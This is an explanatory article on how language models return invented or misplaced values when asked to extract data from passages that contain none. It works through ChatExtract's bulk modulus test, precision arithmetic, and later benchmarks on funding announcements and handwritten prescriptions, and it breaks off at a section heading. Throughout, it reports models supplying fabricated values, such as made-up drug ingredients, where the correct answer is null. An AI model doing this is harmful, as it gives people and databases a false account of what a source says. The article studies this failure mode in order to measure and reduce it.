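# How language models hallucinate data in passages that contain none, and how verification questions suppress it

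## Data extraction with language models and passages that contain no data

Information extraction turns free text into structured records that a computer can sort, search and calculate with. A hospital may want the test results in its doctors' notes, or a materials scientist may want every published measurement of one property. For decades, people had to write rules for each kind of text or train a small model on hand-labelled examples. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, removes most of that work. The user describes the data they want in an instruction (the prompt) and adds a passage, and the model writes the record.

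When a passage does not contain the requested value, a language model often supplies one anyway. Researchers call this kind of output, which the source does not support, a hallucination. Most passages in a real collection contain no data of the kind sought, so even a low rate of hallucination can produce many false values.

### A record and a null

Much of what researchers know about the problem comes from materials science. *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models* (Polak and Morgan, 2023) describes ChatExtract, a series of prompts that pulls property values out of research papers. Each record is a triplet of a material, a value and a unit. One target property was the bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression, which has the same units as pressure, usually gigapascals (GPa).

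Take two invented sentences:

> The annealed alloy Q7 has a bulk modulus of 160 GPa.

> We compressed the annealed alloy Q7 to 30 GPa and saw no change in its crystal structure.

The user wants bulk moduli and supplies a schema, the list of fields to fill in. The correct output for the first sentence is the record (alloy Q7, 160, GPa). The correct output for the second is null, an explicit output meaning that the text does not give the value. The second sentence has a material, a number and the right unit, so it could fill every field, but 30 GPa is the pressure the experimenters applied. It is a data-free passage, meaning one that does not state the value sought, even if it contains other numbers.

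A model has to return an explicit null when it finds no value, because a missing field could also mean that the model skipped it. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDF documents, therefore distinguishes between present, null and missing fields. It counts an omission if the document gives a value but the output lacks the field, and a hallucination if the correct answer is null but the model returns a value. It separates these errors because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination can put false information into whatever system uses the output.

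Current practice follows the same rule. The prompt in *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a prostate cancer study protocol, requires an explicit null for every variable that a patient's documents do not mention. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark of the same name from an extraction software vendor, also requires null for any field the document leaves unanswered. The paper describes inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

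### Four outcomes, two scores

To score a model, a person first extracts the records by hand. The tester then compares the model's output with those records, and the comparison has four basic outcomes.

| The passage holds | The model returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a record | a matching record | true positive |
| a record | null | false negative |
| no record | null | true negative |
| no record | a record | false positive |

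A wrong record from a passage that does hold data is also a false positive. Polak and Morgan counted a match only if the values and units were identical and the names identified the same material, so "Zr-Ni alloy" did not match an alloy with stated proportions of the two elements. A duplicate of an already matched record also counted as a false positive. The one lenient rule applied when a passage held one record and the model returned one wrong record. They counted this as a false positive but not also as a false negative, so it lowered precision but not recall.

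Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct. Recall is the share of the records present in the text that the model correctly extracted. The formulas are:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose a tester runs two models on ten passages with one record each, and both models extract nine records correctly and return null for the tenth. Both have a precision of 9/9, or 100%, and a recall of 9/10, or 90%. The tester then adds forty passages that contain no data. The first model returns null for all forty, and its scores don't change because true negatives appear in neither formula. The second model returns a value for three of the forty, so its precision drops to 9/12, or 75%, while its recall stays at 90%. The first ten passages could not reveal this difference because they all contain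 data.

Evaluators met this problem long before language models. In 1991 the US Naval Ocean Systems Center ran MUC-3, a contest in which programs from fifteen sites filled in templates about terrorist incidents from news articles. In *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor called a response "spurious" if the program filled a slot that was blank in the answer key, and "noncommittal" if the slot was blank in both. Noncommittal responses, equivalent to true negatives, counted toward neither precision nor recall. To discourage developers from generating too much in pursuit of higher scores, Chinchor added a separate measure, overgeneration, which divides the spurious fills by all the fills a program produced. Even so, the official scores penalized a wholly spurious template only once, in the slot for its identifying number, and ignored the false fills inside it. Chinchor noted that this scoring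 penalized programs less for overfilling the database than for underfilling it.

Some recent tests do give credit for a correct null. Zhang and colleagues count every single-valued field toward both precision and recall, including blank ones. If each of the fifty passages above is treated as one field of a form, their rule gives 46 correct out of 50, or 92%, while the standard formula gives a precision of 75%. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard formula gives the share of a database's entries that are correct. A reader comparing "precision" across studies needs to know which formula each study used.

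### How much of a collection holds no data

Polak and Morgan put the ratio of relevant to irrelevant sentences at about 1 to 100, even in papers that a keyword search had already selected as relevant. Nearly all the sentences in a paper about a compound's bulk modulus can be about the sample, the apparatus and other people's work.

Their counts support this figure. To build a test set, they read sentences from papers with bulk modulus data until they had 100 that stated a value. By then they had also labelled 9,164 that did not, most of which contained no digits. They removed these with a simple text pattern, which did not affect the test because in their trials the models never returned a record from a sentence without numbers. That left 1,912 sentences without data, still 19 for every sentence with data. These were harder because papers on mechanical properties often also report Young's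 modulus and the shear modulus, which have similar names, similar magnitudes and the same units. They also give the experimental pressures and the rate at which the bulk modulus changes with pressure.

A second collection had sparser data. A search for papers on the critical cooling rate, the slowest cooling at which a molten alloy still sets as a glass, returned 684 papers with 110,126 sentences. Manual extraction found 721 entries, about one per paper, or one for every 153 sentences. Since one sentence may hold several entries, at most one sentence in 153 contained data.

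Other fields also have passages that contain none of the data sought, in varying proportions. Sundheim's *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* reported that about half of the MUC-3 articles were irrelevant, even though each matched a query for words such as "bombing" and "explosion"; one false match was "social explosion". In biomedicine, *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) examined a standard set of sentences used to train programs to find disease names, and up to half of them name no disease. *GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gave figures for four datasets in relation extraction, where the task is to decide which of several listed relations, if any, a text states between two things it mentions.

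| Collection | What is counted | Share with nothing to extract | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials papers selected by keyword | sentences | about 99% | Polak and Morgan |
| MUC-3 news articles selected by keyword | articles | about 50% | Sundheim |
| BC5CDR-disease | sentences | up to 50% | Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues |
| ACE05 (news, broadcasts, forums) | pairs | 95.6% | Wan and colleagues |
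| SciERC (abstracts of AI papers) | pairs | 90.16% | Wan and colleagues |
| TACRED (news and web text) | pairs | 79.4% | Wan and colleagues |
| SemEval 2010 task 8 (general text) | pairs | 17.4% | Wan and colleagues |

The share of passages that contain no data depends partly on how finely the user divides the text. An article that states a single value counts as a passage with data, but if it is split into sentences, as in ChatExtract, nearly all of the resulting passages contain none.

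### Why this differs from getting a fact wrong

People mostly encounter hallucination when they ask a chatbot a general knowledge question and get a confident wrong answer. In that case, the model relies on what it learned in training and may have no way to check it. In data extraction, the prompt includes the source passage, which determines the correct answer. If the passage contains no data, the model can correctly return null, and anyone can verify that answer by reading the passage, with no knowledge of materials science beyond what the terms mean.

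A value can therefore be true of the world and still be a false positive. Suppose a passage mentions a diamond anvil but gives no bulk modulus, and the model returns diamond's, roughly 440 GPa, from memory. The number is about right, but the record is false because the paper does not report that measurement. Polak and Morgan accordingly required an extracted triplet to match one from the same passage, and did not count matches elsewhere in the collection.

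Tests of abstention, a model's readiness to decline to answer, support keeping the two errors apart. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 20 datasets by the reason a question has no definite answer. In the "answer unknown" category, nobody has an agreed answer and further details would not help. In "underspecified context", the accompanying text lacks a key detail that would make the question answerable. The models tested, among them GPT-4o and o1, did fairly well on the first category and poorly on all the others. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that recognising a famous open question is a different skill from noticing that a paragraph leaves something out, which is the skill extraction needs.

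### From unanswerable questions to invented records

MUC-3 included irrelevant articles to add document filtering to the task. Many later machine reading tests left such cases out. In the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question had its answer in the accompanying paragraph. A program therefore only had to pick the text that looked most related to the question, without checking whether the paragraph answered it.

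*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) closed that gap with SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions. Paid workers wrote each question to fit the paragraph's topic and made sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, shortly after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940; the question is what the 1937 treaty was called. The invented sentence about alloy Q7 at 30 GPa contains the same kind of plausible wrong answer. The best program design had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one, where people scored 89.5. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible ones.

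Models have since improved a great deal, but they still answer some unanswerable questions. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on 10,000 of the questions and found that a Claude model answered 8.50% of the unanswerable ones and a Gemini model 11.26%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered between 28.88% and 51.06% before any further training on the task. Some of the leading models' remaining errors may be correct answers to mislabelled questions, because when Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions, 7 turned out to be answerable. The workers also wrote the questions to mislead, unlike most sentences in a research paper.

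The same weakness appeared when researchers began prompting large models to extract data. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues described it in March 2022, noting that an earlier experiment with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had removed every example with nothing to extract. They kept such examples. Most drug pairs in the data do not interact, but GPT-3 rarely chose "none" when asked how two drugs in a sentence interact. Its precision was 9.6%.

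When extracting disease names, GPT-3 made the opposite error and missed many that were present. The prompts for this task included sample sentences with no disease, which seem to have made the model more likely to give empty answers in general. Adding one more such sample raised the probability of an empty answer from 19.4% to 49.1% on sentences without a disease, as intended, but also from 15.8% to 40.9% on sentences that named one. The model therefore did not become much better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

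By the spring of 2023 several groups were reporting the overfilling error as a general tendency of prompted models. Wan and colleagues called it "overpredicting" in relation extraction. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-NER*, gave an example in which GPT-3 marked "Hendrix" as a place in a headline about a rare Hendrix song. Polak and Morgan measured the error's effect on a database and found that, without follow-up questions, fewer than half of the records GPT-4 extracted were correct.

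## How false values from data-free passages lower precision

Polak and Morgan measured this effect by running ChatExtract on sentences about the bulk modulus with and without its follow-up questions. Without the questions, GPT-4 found almost every true record, and over 99% of what it extracted from sentences with data was correct. But more than half of its total output was false, and almost all of the false records came from sentences that gave no bulk modulus.

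### The bulk modulus test

The test set contained 100 sentences with data, which held 179 records, and 1,912 sentences with numbers but no data. The sentences with data made up about 5% of the set.

ChatExtract first prompts the model to say whether a sentence contains the data sought, and stops there if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the program forms a passage from the paper's title, the preceding sentence, where the material's name often appears, and the sentence itself. The model then judges whether the passage gives one value or several. For one value, separate prompts request the value, the unit and the material, and the model may answer that any of them is missing. For several values, the model fills in a table, and follow-up questions check whether each entry is in the text.

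For the comparison run, Polak and Morgan left out the follow-up questions and kept everything else. The model still had to answer the relevance question and could still say that a value was missing, so any false record in this run had got past both safeguards.

Polak and Morgan scored each passage separately, using the strict matching rules described earlier. A table with three false rows from a data-free passage added three false positives. If a passage held several records and the model returned none, each missing record counted as a false negative. The model could leave out a measurement's uncertainty (the "± 2" in "160 ± 2 GPa"), but if it gave one, the figure had to be right. They noted that many false positives were partly right or had only small errors, so a false positive is not always entirely made up.

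Polak and Morgan tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-chat (70B), which anyone can download. Because OpenAI's default models change, they used fixed versions of both, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. They set the temperature of all three models to zero, which makes a model pick the most probable next token at each step, so its answers are nearly repeatable. They ran LLaMA2 only with the follow-up questions.

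### Results with and without follow-up questions

Each cell gives precision, then recall. The last column covers all passages, including the data-free ones.

| Model | Follow-up questions | Passages with one value | Passages with several values | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82.7% | 90.8% / 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | no | 100% / 100% | 99.2% / 98.4% | 42.7% / 98.9% |
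| GPT-3.5 | yes | 100% / 88.5% | 97.3% / 55.9% | 70.1% / 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 97.9% / 88.5% | 94.0% / 74.0% | 26.5% / 78.2% |
| LLaMA2 | yes | 74.1% / 87.7% | 87.3% / 53.5% | 61.5% / 62.9% |

Without follow-up questions, the two GPT models had a precision of at least 94% on passages with data, but over all passages it was 42.7% for GPT-4 and 26.5% for GPT-3.5. The only difference is that the full set also includes data-free passages, so the loss must come from them. Polak and Morgan concluded that the follow-up questions mainly serve to stop the model from hallucinating data in such passages.

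ChemDataExtractor2, an older extraction program that needs the user to list the property's names and units in advance, reached 57% precision and 31% recall on the same passages. Without follow-up questions, GPT-4 found about three times as many of the true records, but a smaller share of its output was correct.

LLaMA2 also made many errors where the data were present, with a precision of only 74.1% on passages with a single value. Polak and Morgan had tuned their prompts on GPT models, which may have put LLaMA2 at a disadvantage.

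### The same results as counts

The percentages that Polak and Morgan published can be converted to approximate numbers of records. GPT-4 without follow-up questions had a recall of 98.9%, so it correctly extracted about 177 of the 179 true records. Its precision was 42.7%, so it extracted about 415 records in total, of which about 238 were false.

We can use the same method to work out where the false records came from. The recall figures for both GPT models fit a split of 52 true records in passages with one value and 127 in passages with several. With that split, GPT-4 without follow-up questions extracted 125 correct records from the passages with several values, and its precision of 99.2% there means it also extracted one false record. It made no errors in the passages with one value, so the other 237 false records came from data-free passages.

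All the counts in this table are derived:

| Model | Follow-up questions | Correct records | False records, passages with data | False records, data-free passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 177 | 1 | 237 |
| GPT-4 | yes | 157 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 140 | 7 | 381 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 117 | 2 | 48 |

The follow-up questions removed about 222 false records and about 20 correct ones from GPT-4's output, or 11 false records for each correct one. For GPT-3.5, they removed about 338 false records and about 23 correct ones, or nearly 15 to 1.

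A tester who used only the 100 sentences with data would have had good reason to drop the follow-up questions. On those sentences, the questions made GPT-4 lose 20 correct records and removed only one false one.

An earlier study from the same group shows how easily researchers can miss the problem. In *Model-Agnostic Materials Data Extraction from Text Using Language Models* (2023), Polak, Modi and colleagues used GPT models to structure data from sentences that a first step had already sorted as relevant, and a person checked the results. They reported that the model did not tend to make up data, and that its usual errors were incomplete or inexact entries, such as "alloy" for "AlCu alloy".

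The 237 false records amount to about one for every eight data-free passages, but GPT-4 probably went wrong on far fewer than one passage in eight, because one misjudged passage can produce a table with several false records. The comparison run removed follow-up questions only from the branch for several values, so the roughly 221 data-free false records that those questions eliminated must have come from passages that GPT-4 had judged to hold several values. If each of the 52 single records had its own sentence, the other 48 sentences held 127 records, or about 2.6 each. If the false tables were about as long, the 237 false records came from roughly 90 passages, or 5% of the data-free ones. On that estimate, GPT-4 handled 95% of the data-free passages correctly and still produced more false records than true ones.

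### Precision when data are rarer

Precision depends heavily on how many data-free passages the test includes. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, examined this dependence for programs that sort items into two classes. If a program's error rates stay fixed, its precision changes with the ratio of positive to negative items, but its recall does not.

Extraction needs a slightly different formula, because one passage can yield several records. It uses three quantities:

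- p is the share of passages that contain data.
- t is the average number of correct records the model extracts from a passage with data.
- f is the average number of false records it extracts from a data-free passage.

In a collection of N passages, pN contain data and together yield ptN correct records. The remaining (1 − p)N passages yield (1 − p)fN false ones. Dividing the correct records by the total cancels out N:

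Precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The formula omits false records from passages that contain data. GPT-4 produced at most one such record. For GPT-4 without follow-up questions, t is 177/100, or 1.77, and f is 237/1,912, or about 0.124. With follow-up questions, t is 1.57 and f is about 0.0084. The next table uses these values and varies only p.

| Share of passages with data | Precision without follow-up questions | Precision with follow-up questions |
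|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 90.8% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 65.5% |

The 5% row is close to the actual test. If half the passages had contained data, the same model with the same error rates would have had a precision of 93.5%, and few people would have seen a need for follow-up questions. If only 1% had contained data, about seven of every eight records would have been false. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general result that, with fixed error rates, precision approaches zero as the thing sought becomes rarer.

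The two runs can also be compared by the ratio of data-free passages to passages with data at which precision falls to 50%. This ratio is t/f, which for GPT-4 is about 14 without follow-up questions and 188 with them. To keep precision at 90% when only 1% of passages contain data, a model with a similar t could produce only about one false record per 500 data-free passages. Even with follow-up questions, GPT-4 produced one per 120.

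The 1% row assumes that every passage contains numbers, because the models extracted nothing from sentences without numbers. Before Polak and Morgan removed those sentences, only 100 of the 9,264 sentences in their collection (1.1%) contained data. Putting the 7,252 number-free sentences back would lower p to 1.1% but add no false records, so precision would stay at 42.7%. This value of f therefore applies only when p is calculated after removing the sentences without numbers.

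*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision is overstated when a test set has a smaller share of negative cases than real use, and recommends recalculating precision for the real share. Polak, Modi and colleagues provide the figures needed to do this. They took 100 random papers from the results of a search for "bulk modulus" and "crystal", and found that 237 of the 18,408 sentences, or 1.3%, stated a bulk modulus. Keeping only sentences with numbers halved the collection without losing any of the 237, which raised the share to about 2.6%. At that share, GPT-4's recalculated precision is about 27% without follow-up questions and 83% with them.

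These projections assume that f is the same in every collection, but Polak and Morgan's second test suggests that it isn't. They ran the full ChatExtract process, including follow-up questions, on 110,126 sentences about critical cooling rates. It extracted 634 records with a precision of 76.9%, so about 146 were false. In the bulk modulus test, GPT-4 with follow-up questions produced 16 false records from an original 9,164 data-free sentences. At that rate, the cooling-rate papers would have produced about 190 false records from data-free sentences alone, more than the 146 or so from all causes. Polak and Morgan also traced the vast majority of those errors to vaguely named materials and to ranges or limits, such as "0.1" where the text had "<0.1". Data-free passages therefore seem to have caused far fewer false records than the bulk modulus rate predicts. Anyone planning a new database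 would need to measure f on a sample of their own text.

### Limits of the test

The comparison covers one property and one small set of sentences. Polak and Morgan chose the bulk modulus because it is easy to confuse with other quantities, so a property with an unusual unit might cause fewer errors. The results with follow-up questions also depend on a small number of false records. GPT-4 produced only about 16, and eight more would have lowered its precision from 90.8% to 86.7%.

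The test also does not show how follow-up questions would affect passages that the model judges to contain a single value. ChatExtract asks none in this single-value branch because Polak and Morgan found that models usually extract single values correctly. That finding concerns passages that do contain a value. If the model mistakes a number in a data-free passage for a single bulk modulus value, no follow-up question checks the record. Some of GPT-4's 16 remaining false records may have arisen this way, but the published percentages do not divide the data-free passages by branch.

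The models are also out of date. OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 in September 2024 and gpt-4-0314 in March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other researchers can reuse Polak and Morgan's published sentences, but they can no longer repeat the GPT runs through OpenAI's standard service.

A newer model has since done much better on the benchmark. In *Material Database Agent*, Chandrasekhar, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Using a single short prompt and no follow-up questions, they told ten copies of the model to read the passages and extract the unique materials and bulk moduli. They reported 99.23% precision and 100% recall.

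Chandrasekhar and colleagues do not say whether the newer model read the 1,912 data-free passages, so it is unclear how much progress this represents. If it did, it almost eliminated the problem without any verification. If it read only the 100 passages with data, the precision is no advance, because GPT-4 without follow-up questions had already reached about 99.4% on those (177 correct records and one false). The scoring must also have differed from the original. With all 179 records correct, one false record would give a precision of 99.44% and two would give 98.90%, so the original scoring could not have produced 99.23%. The instruction to extract unique values may explain the difference, since merging repeated records would change the total.

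## Fabricated values and values taken from the wrong place in the text

GPT-4 extracted about 237 false records from passages that gave no bulk modulus, but that count does not show where the numbers came from. A false value is either fabricated, meaning it appears nowhere in the source, or misassigned, meaning it appears there but belongs to another property, field or material.

The invented sentence about compressing alloy Q7 to 30 GPa could lead to either kind of error. If the model returns the applied pressure, 30 GPa, as the bulk modulus, the value is misassigned. If it returns 160 GPa, the value is fabricated, because that number is not in the sentence.

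The two kinds of error need different checks. A program can catch most fabricated values by searching the text for the number. The same search would find 30 GPa, so the program would accept it. To reject that value, a person or a model has to read the sentence and work out what the 30 GPa refers to.

A model can also pair a value with the wrong material. If a sentence gives bulk moduli of 160 GPa for alloy Q7 and 145 GPa for alloy Q8, the record (alloy Q7, 145, GPa) is false even though each of its three parts is in the text.

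Both terms describe where a value can be found, not necessarily how the model produced it. For example, a model may invent a project length of "3 years" when the same phrase happens to appear elsewhere in a long document.

### Why bulk modulus values are easy to confuse

The bulk modulus (K) is closely related to the two other kinds of stiffness that papers often report with it in the same unit: Young's modulus (E), the resistance to stretching, and the shear modulus (G), the resistance to a change of shape. In a material with the same properties in every direction, two textbook formulas connect the three:

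K = E / (3 × (1 − 2ν))

G = E / (2 × (1 + ν))

Here ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. Many metals have a ratio of about 1/3, and at exactly 1/3 the bulk modulus equals Young's modulus. An alloy with that exact ratio and a Young's modulus of 160 GPa would have a bulk modulus of 160 GPa and a shear modulus of 60 GPa. A program that checked only for the right unit and a plausible size would accept any of these three values as a bulk modulus.

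Applied pressures can pass the same check. High-pressure experiments often reach tens of gigapascals, and many softer solids have bulk moduli in that range.

The rate at which the bulk modulus changes with pressure is easier to screen out because it is a pressure divided by a pressure, so it has no unit. But its symbol is usually the bulk modulus symbol with a prime mark added, and the bulk modulus symbol also varies. When Polak and Morgan set up ChemDataExtractor2 for comparison, they had to list B, K and several versions with a zero.

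The critical cooling rate is similarly hard to extract. Researchers often find it by trying several cooling rates, so a paper may report many ordinary rates of similar size in the same units. Searching for the word "critical" does not reliably identify the right value, because some papers write "cooling rate for vitrification" instead, and many also report other critical quantities, such as the critical casting diameter.

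### What the sentences without numbers show

Polak and Morgan's models returned nothing from sentences without numbers. This suggests that a number in the text usually triggers the error, as one would expect if many of the false values were misassigned.

This does not show that the models could not invent values. ChatExtract's prompts told them not to return data from sentences without numbers. The models also very rarely judged such a sentence relevant, so they seldom reached the step at which they could have invented a value. When a sentence did contain a number, the model could still have returned a different one. Polak and Morgan describe the false records as hallucinated data, but their published scores do not separate fabricated values from misassigned ones.

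### An error analysis that separates the two

Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, did publish such a breakdown. They were building a database of British research funding from announcements by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. Details such as a project's length often appear only in the running text of an announcement, so the researchers used a language model to extract them. The paper does not name the model.

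For the test, they annotated 101 announcements by hand. Each had up to six fields: the minimum and maximum award, the total fund, the percentage of costs that UKRI pays, and the minimum and maximum duration. This produced 489 questions. They prompted the model to use only information explicitly stated in the document and to answer null otherwise.

Given each full announcement, the model answered 85.3% of the questions correctly. The best set-up reached 87.7% by first ranking the sections of the announcement by relevance and giving the model at most five of them. Thorne and colleagues then classified all 60 errors this set-up made:

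| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Value returned where the correct answer was null: value of another field | 17 |
| Value returned where the correct answer was null: found nowhere in the document | 26 |
| Value returned where the correct answer was null: found in the document's metadata table | 3 |
| Value returned where the correct answer was null: found elsewhere in the text, in an unrelated context | 1 |
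| Wrong value returned where the document gave one | 9 |
| Null returned where the document gave a value | 4 |

In 47 of the 60 errors, the model supplied a value when it should have answered null. Thorne and colleagues call 17 of these field confusion and the other 30 hallucination. They define a hallucination as a plausible value that does not appear in the document, yet they traced four of the 30 to the document. So 26 of the 47 values were fabricated, and the other 21 appeared somewhere in the document.

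In nine of the 17 field confusions, the model mixed up the maximum and minimum duration. In four others, it gave the total fund as the maximum award. Some announcements make this mistake more likely by saying that applicants can apply for a share of "up to" the total fund, which literally allows one applicant to receive everything, although this does not happen in practice.

The maximum award was the hardest field, with an accuracy of 66.7%. The accuracies for each field imply that it accounted for 24 of the 60 errors. Thorne and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to frequent confusion with the total fund, but they counted only four such confusions, so most of the field's errors must have had other causes.

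The 87.7% accuracy hides how often a value in the database would be wrong, because it includes every correct null. The paper does not state how many of the 489 questions had no answer, but it allows an estimate. It lists a share of "unknown" answers for each set-up, 55.4% for the best one. If this is the share of questions the model answered with null, as seems likely, the results divide as follows:

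| | Model returned a value | Model returned null |
|---|---|---|
| Document gives a value | 162 correct, 9 wrong | 4 |
| Document gives no value | 47 | 267 |

On this estimate, the model filled in 47 of 314 blank fields, or 15%. It returned 218 values, of which 162 were correct, for a precision of 74%. A perfect search for values missing from the document would remove the 26 fabricated ones and raise precision to 84%. Raising it to 95% would also require removing the 21 values that were in the document but did not answer the question.

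The proportions may not hold for other texts. Thorne and colleagues tested one model on one kind of document, and a typical announcement runs to thousands of words. A longer text contains more numbers that a model could misassign or that an invented value could match by chance.

### How two benchmarks score a blank field

Most benchmarks do not separate fabricated values from values taken from the wrong place in the text. They also differ in how they score a field for which the document gives no value. The two unrelated benchmarks named *ExtractBench*, for example, score such fields differently.

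Suppose a data sheet for alloy Q7 gives values for nine of ten fields and leaves the bulk modulus blank. A model extracts the nine values correctly. For the tenth field, it can return null, omit the field, or return 160 GPa.

| Output for the blank field | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Standard formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | agrees with the answer key | precision 10/10, recall 10/10 | precision 9/9, recall 9/9 |
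| field left out | "missing", a separate state from null | precision 10/10, recall 10/10 | precision 9/9, recall 9/9 |
| 160 GPa | hallucination | precision 9/10, recall 9/10 | precision 9/10, recall 9/9 |

Ferguson and colleagues define an omission only for fields that have a value in the document, so their definitions do not specify whether a model loses credit for leaving out a blank field.

Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null, so a model is not penalized for leaving out a blank field. An invented value lowers precision and recall equally, and so does a missed one. If the sheet did give a bulk modulus and the model returned null, both scores would again be 9/10. For single-valued fields, comparing precision with recall therefore does not show whether a model tends to invent values or to miss them, as it would with the standard formulas.

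If the model had copied 30 GPa from a test pressure printed on the sheet, each column would show the same result as for 160 GPa.

### What the two benchmarks found

Neither *ExtractBench* paper reports how often each model filled in blank fields.

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents. Their main finding was that only 107 of 210 attempts produced valid output that followed the schema, and no model did so for financial reports with a 369-field schema. In the valid outputs, between 65% and 80% of fields were correct, depending on the model. They do not report how many of the incorrect fields were hallucinations, although their scoring method defines that category. The prompt would also have complicated such a count, because it instructed the models to extract "all the required information" and never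 mentioned null.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents and instructed the general-purpose models to return null when a field was absent. Their set of dense documents, many of them forms with blank fields, comes closest to testing for false values. On this set, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 95.4% when it worked as a coding agent that could inspect the files and run programs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.5%.

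These scores count misread values, missed values and complete failures as well as fabrications, so they can't be used as fabrication rates. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no usable output for 43 of the 370 documents, mostly because the schema or document exceeded size limits, and each of those scored zero. The vendor's own product ranked first.

One published example of models filling blank fields uses a one-page statement of medical claims, in which each claim has a status but the status of the individual service line is blank. Datalab, a commercial extraction service, copied the claim's status into the blank field for two claims. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, filled both blanks with a section heading and also returned the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the name of two patients. All of these values were on the page, so searching it for the returned text would not have caught these errors.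 Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent, correctly left both status fields null.

### Measured rates on medical prescriptions

In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) report a fabrication rate for each model. They collected 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Two people annotated each one, marking every field as clear, partly legible, blurred or not visible. Each model received an image and a schema, and processed every prescription three times, for 600 runs per model. Any value a model returned for a field that was not visible counted as a fabrication.

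The benchmark also sorts fabrications by how much harm they could do. The most serious tier covers drugs that are not on the prescription and wrong active ingredients for drugs that are. The second covers clinical details, such as a diagnosis or laboratory test, and the third covers administrative details, such as the prescriber's registration.

| Model | Blank fields filled | Medication fabrications | Clinical fabrications | Administrative fabrications | All fabrications per run |
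|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 600 | 790 | 381 | 2.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 446 | 595 | 325 | 2.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 530 | 833 | 474 | 3.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 549 | 892 | 770 | 3.69 |

The percentages are based on about 11,215 blank fields for each model. They do not correspond directly to the counts, because the counts record one event per invented entry and include errors on fields that were not blank.

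Prescriptions usually give only a drug's brand name, so the schema requires the model to supply the active ingredient from its own knowledge. Most of the medication fabrications were wrong ingredients for real drugs rather than invented drugs. This explains how GPT-5.6 could fill the fewest blank fields and still have the most medication fabrications. A wrong ingredient is a serious error in a pharmacy, but the clinical and administrative columns are closer to the problem of data-free passages, where the correct answer is null.

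Even at the lowest rate, 7.4%, extracting a field that is present in only one of every 100 documents would produce about seven false values and at most one true value.

Somil and colleagues also measured how often each model attempted fields that were hard to read but that a person had deciphered. The two models that attempted the most, Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.6%) and Claude Opus 5 (80.1%), also filled the most blanks. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between willingness to answer and restraint. But GPT-5.6 attempted 77.8% of the hard fields, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than Claude Opus 5, and its rate of filling blanks was 13 points lower. On clearly legible fields, the two models' attempt rates differed by less than one point.

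The benchmark does not record whether a value given for a blank field came from elsewhere on the prescription. Its rates therefore combine fabricated and misassigned values and do not show how many of these errors a simple search of the page would catch.

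## Why models answer when the text holds no answer

In the bulk modulus test without follow-up questions, GPT-4 seems to have returned false records from about one data-free passage in twenty. Researchers have proposed several causes for such errors, and more than one may operate at once. Most of their evidence comes from arithmetic problems and reading tests, so we can only infer that it applies to data extraction.

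### Requests that presuppose an answer

A request for "the bulk modulus in this text" implies that the text gives one, and so does a schema that requires a value in every field. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured how much the wording of a request affects models' answers. They gave three open-weight models passages with questions, and many of the questions could not be answered from the passage. One prompt only asked for an answer, while another also told the model how to reply if the passage did not contain one.

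With the extra instruction, Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, identified the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 with an F1 score of 91.5, up from 37.3. On Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs, the score rose from 5.7 to 85.6. The model could identify most of the unanswerable questions, but it rarely did so when the prompt only asked for an answer.

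But presupposition can't explain everything, because GPT-4 produced its false records even though ChatExtract's prompts let it reply that a sentence was irrelevant or a value was missing.

### Numbers that seem to fill the gap

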